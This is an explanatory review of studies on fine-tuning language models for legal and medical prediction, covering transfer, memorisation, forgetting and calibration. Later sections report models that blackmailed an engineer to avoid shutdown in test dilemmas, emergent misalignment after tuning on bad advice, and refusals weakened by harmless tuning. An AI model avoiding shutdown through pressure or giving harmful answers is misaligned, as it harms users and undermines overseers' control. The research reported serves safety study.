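Civil and criminal judgments differ in vocabulary, structure and the questions they answer. In *JurisCTC*, Kang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chinese cases of one type and tested it on the other. The model predicted whether the court supported the plaintiff in civil cases and whether the defendant was guilty in criminal cases. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, as a classifier, so the study did not test instruction tuning.

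After training on civil cases alone, BERT predicted 43.5% of criminal verdicts correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 93% of all defendants in the test "not guilty", although 56.5% were guilty. Labelling every defendant "guilty" would therefore have been more accurate. After training on criminal cases alone, BERT scored 64.4% on civil cases, where always siding with the plaintiff would have scored 57%.

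Kang and colleagues then added documents from the target field without their outcomes, and trained the model to represent civil and criminal texts in similar ways. Accuracy rose to 76.6% on criminal cases and 78.8% on civil ones. The best general model they prompted, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.8% and 59.7%. If this result holds up, it would be useful to a law firm that has plenty of files in a new area of law but no labels for them.

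There are two reasons for doubt. One part of the training objective pulls together cases with the same label from both fields, and Kang and colleagues don't make clear whether that label is the field or the outcome. If it is the outcome, the model learned from answers in the target field, and the test doesn't measure transfer without labels. The criminal data is also strange, because nearly half of the cases are labelled "not guilty", although Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a hundred.

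Hospital documents vary in similar ways. A discharge summary usually names the diagnosis that doctors settled on, while an admission note lists symptoms and suspicions. A model tuned to predict diagnoses from summaries could therefore seem far more accurate than it would be when a patient arrives. Templates and abbreviations also differ between hospitals. In 2023, Lavender Jiang and colleagues trained NYUTron, a small language model, on notes from New York University's hospitals, and reported that further training on one site's notes could improve its predictions there. This supports local tuning, but hospitals within one health system are an easier test than unrelated ones.

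### When a model has to work through a whole case

Most benchmarks give a model the correct result of every earlier step in a case. But a judge who misunderstands what the parties disagree about will probably look for the wrong facts and apply the wrong law. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how such early mistakes affect later steps, using 1,000 Chinese lawsuits over traffic accidents. It divides each case into nine tasks across four stages: classifying the claim, identifying the points in dispute, writing the reasons and deciding the result.

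Gemini 3 Pro did well on many of the tasks when Chen and colleagues scored each one separately and supplied the correct answers from earlier stages. It scored 0.98 on classifying the claim and 0.92 on picking out the relevant facts. Its lowest score was 0.54, on naming the exact articles of law, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.08 on the same task.

Moderate error rates compound quickly over nine tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each would complete all nine 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Chen and colleagues multiplied Gemini's nine scores and got 7.9%, compared with 5.0% for Qwen3, the next best. Several of the scores measure how similar two texts are, not the share of answers that are correct, so these products are not real success rates.

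Gemini and Qwen then worked through the cases using their own earlier answers, and a case ended whenever the model scored zero on a task. About half of Gemini's first failures were in identifying the points in dispute, while Qwen failed most often when picking out the facts. The average combined scores were 7.2% for Gemini and 5.1% for Qwen, counting only the cases that reached the last task.

Even this test is easier than a forecast, since from the third stage on the prompt includes the facts that the court found proven.

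Chen and colleagues tried three legal models on 100 of the simpler cases and left them out of the main comparison because they did so badly. The models could partly do the easier tasks, but more than half of their output on the other tasks was unusable. When asked which laws applied, one model listed hospital discharge records and inpatient bills. All three were older models, and newer ones might do better. But their failures are similar to those on LFPBench, where legal models also struggled with tasks unlike the ones they had trained on.

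### Cases the model already knows

Removing every hint from a document doesn't help if the model memorised the case during pretraining. In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models had memorised cases from the European Court of Human Rights, especially widely discussed ones.

Memorisation can also create a false gain from tuning. An untuned model may have memorised a verdict but not use it when prompted to weigh the facts. Tuning on published cases rewards the model for recalling verdicts, because the recalled answers are correct. Accuracy on other old cases may then rise without improving predictions for cases that are still open.

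High accuracy on old cases could come from memory or skill. In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) tested how well models sorted decisions into 15 topics. A DeepSeek model adapted to the task got 82.4% right and LEGAL-BERT got 79.3%, but the two were about equal on 279 narrower topics. Despite its title, the study did not test whether the models remembered the cases. DeepSeek's lead could have come from memory, but also from reading up to 5,000 tokens of each opinion, far more than LEGAL-BERT can process at once.

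Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, directly tested whether models answer from memory of the cases. In each of 5,314 questions, a model reads a passage from a US opinion that cites another case and chooses which of five summaries describes what the cited case decided. Arvin had a language model replace the case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

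*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeated the test on 406 questions with newer models and also showed them the citation without the rest of the passage. Random guessing would get 20% right.

| Accuracy | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Citation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 90.1% | 89.4% | 71.2% |
| d1-ultra | 86.2% | 84.0% | 63.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.8% | 77.1% | 45.3% |
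| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 73.8% | 73.3% | 41.7% |

All four models had clearly learned about many of the cases, but they barely needed that knowledge when given the passage. However, the changes in Arvin's version affected only about a tenth of the text, so a model that had memorised the passage itself might still have recognised it.

Memory probably matters more in forecasting, where the text doesn't settle the answer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to forecast the outcome of a US disability-benefits appeal as if the date were 29 December 2017. The court rejected the appeal two months later. The model gave the claimant no chance of winning, and all five of its supporting claims described the ruling itself. When another method made the model replace those claims with information from before that date, the model put her chance at 15%.

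A model's supposed memories can also be wrong. In a similar test in *TEMPO* (2026), with a cutoff of 4 June 2018, a model listed six pieces of evidence, three of which came from after that date. One of those three was an appeals court's decision against the claimant, but according to the test's records, she won. The model had probably confused her case with another or made the decision up.

### Testing on cases decided after training

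The best protection against memorisation in a tuned model is to test it only on cases decided after the cutoff dates of both its pretraining data and its tuning data. A developer's stated cutoff isn't always reliable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that models' reported and effective cutoffs differ, and mentions one with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the president in 1936.

A model may be less accurate on recent cases because it memorised older ones, or because the law, the mix of cases or the style of judgments has changed. Ovcharov compared models with different training cutoffs to separate these explanations. All nine were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on decisions up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memorisation were the cause, Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data ends in December 2023 and so includes none of the later decisions, should have lost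 more than models that could have seen both sets. It lost 2.4 points, but Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, lost the most. The later decisions were probably just slightly harder. However, most of these tasks involve identifying things such as the type of court, where memorisation would help less than in forecasting who wins.

The same approach can test whether a gain from tuning comes from remembered verdicts. Suppose tuning raises accuracy by ten points on cases from before the general model's cutoff and by four points on later cases. The four points can't come from remembered verdicts, but up to six of the ten might, unless the later cases are harder to learn for some other reason. A researcher could check this by repeating the comparison with a general model whose pretraining ended before both sets of cases. If tuning that model also produces a much smaller gain on the later cases,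 memory doesn't explain the difference.

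## What narrow tuning does to the rest of a model's behaviour

A hospital that has tuned a model to predict diagnoses may also want it to summarise letters or answer patients' questions. Tuning can change how the model does these tasks even though the training set has no examples of them.

### Why tuning on one task disturbs others

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that a model had before tuning. It happens because different tasks share weights and the training loss covers only one of them. Write g for the gradient of the tuning loss (the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest) and h for the gradient of the loss on some other task. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, so the loss on the other task changes by about

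−η (g · h)

Suppose the tuned task has gradient g = (2, 1) and another task has gradient h = (1, 1). Their dot product is 3, so a tuning step also improves the other task, which is transfer. If h is (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is −1 and the step makes the other task worse. Ordinary tuning doesn't calculate h, so nothing prevents thousands of these harmful steps.

A model that scores worse after tuning may still have the ability being tested. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites one study that found tuning distorts how a model identifies the task it has been given but leaves the underlying skill in place. For example, a model tuned to answer with a single letter might reply "B" when asked for a summary, even though it could still write one.

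*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the best predictor of how much a model forgot was how far tuning had moved its answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p₀ log(p₀/p) over all possible answers, where p₀ is the probability of an answer before tuning and p is its probability afterwards. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the paper's language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

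Suppose a model gives "affirmed" a probability of 0.7 and "reversed" 0.3. If tuning moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.15. If it moves them to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.78, five times as large, although the prediction is the same. Training a model until it is nearly certain may therefore cause extra forgetting without making it more accurate.

### LoRA, full tuning and reinforcement learning

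Evidence is mixed on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full tuning. Many developers expect it to, because it trains far fewer weights. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several language tasks one after another. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully tuned models had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. The LoRA models had probably learned less to begin with, so they had less to forget.

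*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports the opposite for a Qwen2.5 model trained on clinical guidelines. On tests unrelated to the guidelines, full tuning lowered average accuracy by 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data, while LoRA lowered it by as much as 6.0. LoRA's largest losses, of 11 and 14 points, were on a test of following instructions. In machine translation, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that the two methods caused about equal forgetting. Developers therefore can't assume that LoRA protects a model's other abilities.

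Reinforcement learning has done less damage than instruction tuning to a model's other abilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable, whereas instruction tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods, with dozens of different settings, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with instruction tuning.

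Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because a model's own answers are already fairly probable, so reinforcing them requires a smaller shift. In the image experiment, supervised training on correct labels chosen to keep the shift as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the training method. If so, reinforcement learning may help less with one-letter legal labels, which leave no choice of wording, than with written explanations. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that the model learned science questions faster with supervised tuning than with reinforcement learning, but that supervised tuning disrupted more of its internal mechanisms.

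### Weakened refusals after harmless tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with crimes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that tuning on harmless data can undo part of this training. The researchers tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as maximally harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers suggested that the new tuning had overwritten some of the safety training, or that training the models to be helpful had conflicted with it.

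Later work shows that the type of training data matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune seven chat models on five harmless datasets, three times each. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

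| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

MedQA is the closest of the five to expert prediction, so this result is reassuring. A plausible explanation is that the instruction datasets train a model to start helping with any request, while exam questions have little in common with a request for help with a crime. But GSM8K did cause three failures, all in OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA tuning on GSM8K, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals in the tests by Cao and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the details of training,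 so a good result in one study may not hold in another. Full tuning did more damage than LoRA. Llama trained on the instruction datasets complied with 54 to 84% of harmful requests after full tuning and 34 to 59% after LoRA.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had forgotten which requests are harmful. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to 138 tuned models. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before on all of them, including a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, where a model begins to compute its reply, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals. These models still distinguished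 harmful requests from harmless ones but were less likely to refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that tuning disrupts the process by which recognising a harmful request leads to refusing it. The probe results are correlational, though, and don't prove that the change before the answer causes the compliance.

Weakened refusals matter little in a program that accepts only court opinions and returns only a letter, but they do matter if the organisation also offers the tuned model as a chatbot.

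### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on deliberately bad answers can make it behave badly on other tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, and it hardly appeared when the requests said that the insecure code was for teaching, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

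Edward Turner and colleagues got larger effects by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Some of their models, with as few as 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained coherent in 99% of answers. Similar financial data in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets or to borrow for speculation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misaligned share of a 70-billion-weight Llama model's answers from 0% to 40.7%.

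*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, has the most useful controls for judging ordinary expert tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the correct answers did not make it broadly misaligned, but training it on either kind of wrong answer did, and the subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm.

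Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make such advice more probable. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the tuned models behave better. Other researchers put more weight on the intent that the data imply, which fits the result of the teaching control, or on the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

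Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open-weight models on 13 bad datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. They scored each change as (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r and r′ are the rates of misbehaviour before and after tuning, so a rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and were near zero for models trained on good answers to the same prompts. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on general tests. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual design, which left fewer places to apply LoRA. The original insecure-code result largely failed to reproduce. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average misbehaviour rate after training on insecure code rounded to zero, although the broader tests still found more discrimination.

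Small effects are also hard to measure. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A small Llama model trained on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time. A rate of 5% may therefore be weak evidence about the training data, though 40% is far outside this range.

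Training data for expert prediction usually aren't deliberately bad. A court database contains coding errors, but its labels are mostly right, and a mistaken "affirmed" doesn't encourage anyone to do something dangerous. Misalignment is a more realistic risk for models tuned on written advice, especially if another model wrote it and nobody checked it. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters.

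### Training on reasons

Tuning can also improve behaviour outside the training set. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option, averaged over three such tests.

| Further training | Amount of data | Harmful option taken |
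|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data gave better results in those audits, despite resembling the test much less. The quality of the advice data also mattered. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

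This resembles a problem in legal prediction, where a higher score on familiar cases may not carry over to other courts. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct rather than accuracy, and mostly used two sizes of Claude model, so their results don't establish that legal prediction models should train on judges' reasons as well as verdicts. In the Indian appeals experiments, adding explanations to the training data did little on its own.

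### What the remedies cost

One remedy for forgetting is to mix general data into the tuning set. The Brazilian clinical project tried this, drawing half of its training data from general web text. With the smaller clinical dataset, adding the web text raised scores on unrelated tests by only about half a point and lowered the score on one of the two clinical benchmarks by about six points. With more clinical data, the benefit was even smaller. The choice of general data may explain these poor results, since raw web text gives a model little practice in following instructions.

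Mixing examples of refusals into the tuning data partly offsets the rise in harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of maximally harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 examples did not reduce the rate any further.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and five showed almost no emergent misalignment. It did not train the same models without the chat data, so some of them may have been resistant anyway. Misalignment can also be reversed quickly after it appears. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1% in their insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code.

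Another option is to penalise the model for moving away from its original answers:

total loss = tuning loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour, but if it is too large the model can't learn the new task. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found settings that, combined with some general data, greatly reduced forgetting without slowing learning.

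Stopping early limits the total change to the weights. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, its value depended on the task. On chemistry and tool use, most of the forgetting came as the model approached its highest accuracy, so stopping a few points short would have avoided much of it. On maths, even small gains in accuracy came with a lot of forgetting. Stopping early also gives refusals only limited protection. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusals, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 steps. Stopping early can also substantially reduce accuracy on legal labelling, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' models were still improving at 1,000 examples per task.

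LoRA also allows a simpler solution, because it leaves the original weights fixed. A hospital that runs its own model can load the added matrices for diagnosis and switch them off for everything else. The tuned model stays just as accurate at diagnosis, and with the matrices off, the model behaves exactly as it did before tuning. Switching doesn't help when a single request combines the prediction with other work, such as explaining the diagnosis to a patient.

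## How tuned models come to be confidently wrong

Switching off a model's added weights protects its other abilities but doesn't correct mistakes on the tuned task. People who rely on the predictions need to know which ones to check, and they would naturally look at the model's confidence. Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 1,000 appeals, each with 95% confidence. If that confidence were accurate, about 50 predictions would be wrong. If the model is right only 80% of the time, 200 are wrong, and they have the same confidence as the 800 correct ones.

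### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70% of the predictions to which it gives 70% confidence. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

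where N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the example above, every prediction falls into one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95|, or 15 percentage points. If 600 predictions had 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 400 had 65% confidence and 60% accuracy, it would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

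A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In a court where 20% of appeals succeed, a model that predicts dismissal every time with 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, although it never identifies a successful appeal. It would also be miscalibrated in a court with a different base rate.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

"Confidence" can mean several things. A model that answers "A" gives that token a probability, which a program can read if the model's provider makes it available. A model can also write that it is 90% sure, but it generates that number as text, so it may not match the token probability. Most chatbot users see neither number and have to judge confidence by tone.

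A model's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language model errors, found that models hedged in only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and that 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer, a reader who assumed the less certain-sounding one was wrong would be correct about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

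Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out essential information, such as which person or place they were about. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A legal question that doesn't name a country could cause the same problem. Long explanations in legal language, like those tuned Llama wrote for Indian appeals, may make such answers more convincing.

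Models can also be overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when it came from the user. In another test, they asked for a percentage for each of four options in turn, only one of which was right. A model that answered 100% every time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 75 points. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had an ECE of 71, compared with 46 for the version with only pretraining.

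### Training on one right answer

The training loss itself doesn't favour overconfidence. Suppose 80 of 100 similar appeals succeed. A model that gives each one an 80% chance of success has an average loss of −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or 0.50, which is the lowest possible if it can't tell the appeals apart. If it gave each one a 99% chance, its average loss would be 0.93. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that models are usually well calibrated after pretraining because training tends to scale their high probabilities up or down if that would lower the loss.

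Tuning on a small dataset is different because the model can tell the appeals apart. Each judgment has its own names, dates and facts, and a single label. A model that trains on a few thousand judgments several times can memorise the labels and give each one a probability close to 100%, including those of the 20 appeals that failed. This brings the training loss close to zero. The model may remain nearly certain on new cases, even though it has no memorised labels for them.

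In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they trained the model on questions it could already answer, its accuracy on test questions stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. Its average confidence ended up above 85% on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that each further pass through the training data raised token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this, because the extra training seems harmless.

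### Training on facts the model did not know

Tuning can also teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They repeated each question many times with different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

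The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a copy had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, but its test accuracy had fallen, especially if many of the training facts were unknown. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, a copy trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98% on the same questions throughout.

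Fifty passes is far more than most projects use (Lawma 8B had three), so the damage in ordinary tuning is probably smaller. The experiment also tested recall. A model labelling a court opinion it is given doesn't need to recall the facts, so this mechanism matters more for models that answer legal questions without a document.

Later studies suggest how the damage happens, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two of them. In one, Katie Kang and colleagues found that a tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses were all specific and definite, the model's will be too. In the other, a different team found that names learned in tuning became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

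Wang and colleagues found that calibration was better after tuning on unknown material and worse after tuning on known material. This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, but they counted wrong answers, whereas Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. Known examples are easy to fit, so confidence rises quickly while accuracy has little room to improve. With unknown examples, the two rose together. Removing a quarter of the known examples from the training set was not a reliable fix, as it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

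### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". CaselawQA, the benchmark used for Lawma, also rewards guessing because it reports the share of correct answers.

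Ranking models by accuracy can favour one that makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer aiming for a high accuracy score would reject the method.

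This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of any particular model's overconfidence they cause. In specialised tuning, their effect is probably indirect. Developers try several training settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy, and their training examples seldom include a case where the right response is to decline to answer.

### When the right answer is not on the list

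A conventional classifier has to choose an outcome from its list, even if none fits. A language model can in principle write anything, but tuning on a fixed set of labels makes every other answer very improbable. The scoring method can also hide how little probability the model gives to any of the labels. Suppose a model gives "theft" a probability of 3% and "fraud" and "robbery" 0.5% each, with the remaining 96% on other text. A program that compares only the three charges will divide by their total of 4% and report 75% confidence in theft.

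In Chinese criminal law, for example, the public datasets that researchers use to train models to predict charges consist almost entirely of convictions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, therefore built LJPIV, a benchmark in which half of the defendants are innocent. They used a language model to rewrite real cases so that the defendant had a defence, and five legal annotators checked samples of the results and corrected them over several rounds. In one rewritten case, the defendant cut down 3 cubic metres of trees, less than the 10 at which illegal logging becomes a crime. Other defendants acted in self-defence or were too young to be criminally responsible.

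DISC-LawLLM, the best of the three legal models tested, was tuned on data that included 27,000 examples of judgment prediction. It named the right charge for 61.07% of the guilty defendants and acquitted none of the innocent ones. Its F1 score was 0.295, and the other two scored about 0.2.

Tuning can't explain the whole failure, because Qwen2-7B, a general model, scored only 0.271 with a plain prompt. That prompt asked for a conviction, so it too left little room for an acquittal. Prompting partly corrected the general model, whose accuracy rose from 29.8% to 50.7% when it was asked separately about the charge, any justification such as self-defence, and the defendant's age and mental state. Zhang and colleagues did not try these prompts on the legal models.

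They also tuned Qwen2-7B on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants, and tested it on cases from the same source and two others.

| Qwen2-7B on LJPIV | Same source: accuracy | Same source: F1 | LeCaRD: accuracy | LeCaRD: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 29.8% | 0.27 | 22.5% | 0.22 |
| Untuned, three-step prompt | 50.7% | 0.33 | 42.5% | 0.32 |
| Tuned directly on the verdicts | 82.7% | 0.61 | 52.5% | 0.08 |
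| Tuned on the three steps | 87.0% | 0.67 | 56.3% | 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that including acquittals in the tuning data helps on cases from new sources as well as on cases from the training source. The results on LeCaRD, a collection of 80 cases, are less encouraging than the accuracies suggest. Half of the defendants there are innocent, so acquitting everybody would give 50% accuracy. The directly tuned model had 52.5% accuracy and an F1 score far below the untuned model's, which suggests that it acquitted almost everybody. On cases from this new source, adding acquittals seems to have changed the model's automatic answer from guilty to innocent.

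The artificial cases may also have made acquittals easier to spot, since a model wrote the passages that cleared the defendant. Acquittals are very rare in Chinese courts, so a model trained on equal numbers of acquittals and convictions would probably acquit far too many people in practice.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made this problem widely known. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. The plot covers one now-obsolete model and doesn't show what instruction tuning does.

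More recently, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, which has four options per question, to compare six open-weight models before and after their developers instruction-tuned them. They took the probability a model gave each option letter as its confidence in that option.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
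| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 42 points, which implies that it was close to 100% confident in nearly every answer. The paper describes ECE as an average over all four options, but a model with this error rate that was always certain would then have an ECE of only about 21 points, so the figures probably cover just the chosen answers. In each family, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one, which is a concern because specialised tuning often starts from a small model.

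The chat format caused part of the loss of calibration, but the tuned models were still much worse calibrated than the pretrained ones when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted both in the same way. Developers usually combine instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) looked at instruction tuning more directly and found overconfidence on MMLU in several open models, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

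Wang and colleagues tuned models on a single task, then measured how they performed when the questions changed. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B tuned with LoRA on OpenBookQA. The last column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals the model's average confidence if it is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
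|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (the tuned task) | 84.8% | 11.2 | 96% |
| Science, easy set | 84.1% | 13.5 | 98% |
| Science, hard set | 79.1% | 18.0 | 97% |
| Business | 79.2% | 18.4 | 98% |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2 | 97% |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4 | 97% |

Accuracy fell by 11 points between the tuned task and psychology, but confidence barely changed. A user could not have told from the model's confidence that it was working outside its training field. The comparison has no scores for the model before this tuning, so some of the overconfidence may predate it.

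Small training sets may worsen calibration, and many specialised projects have only a few hundred labels. In another of their experiments, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.5 points after tuning on 580 examples and 14.8 points after tuning on 2,258 examples of the same task.

None of these studies used court cases, and no published study appears to compare a language model's calibration before and after tuning on court outcomes. But legal forecasts need not be overconfident. The classifier that Lera and colleagues built for American civil cases was nearly always right when it was highly confident of a win or a loss.

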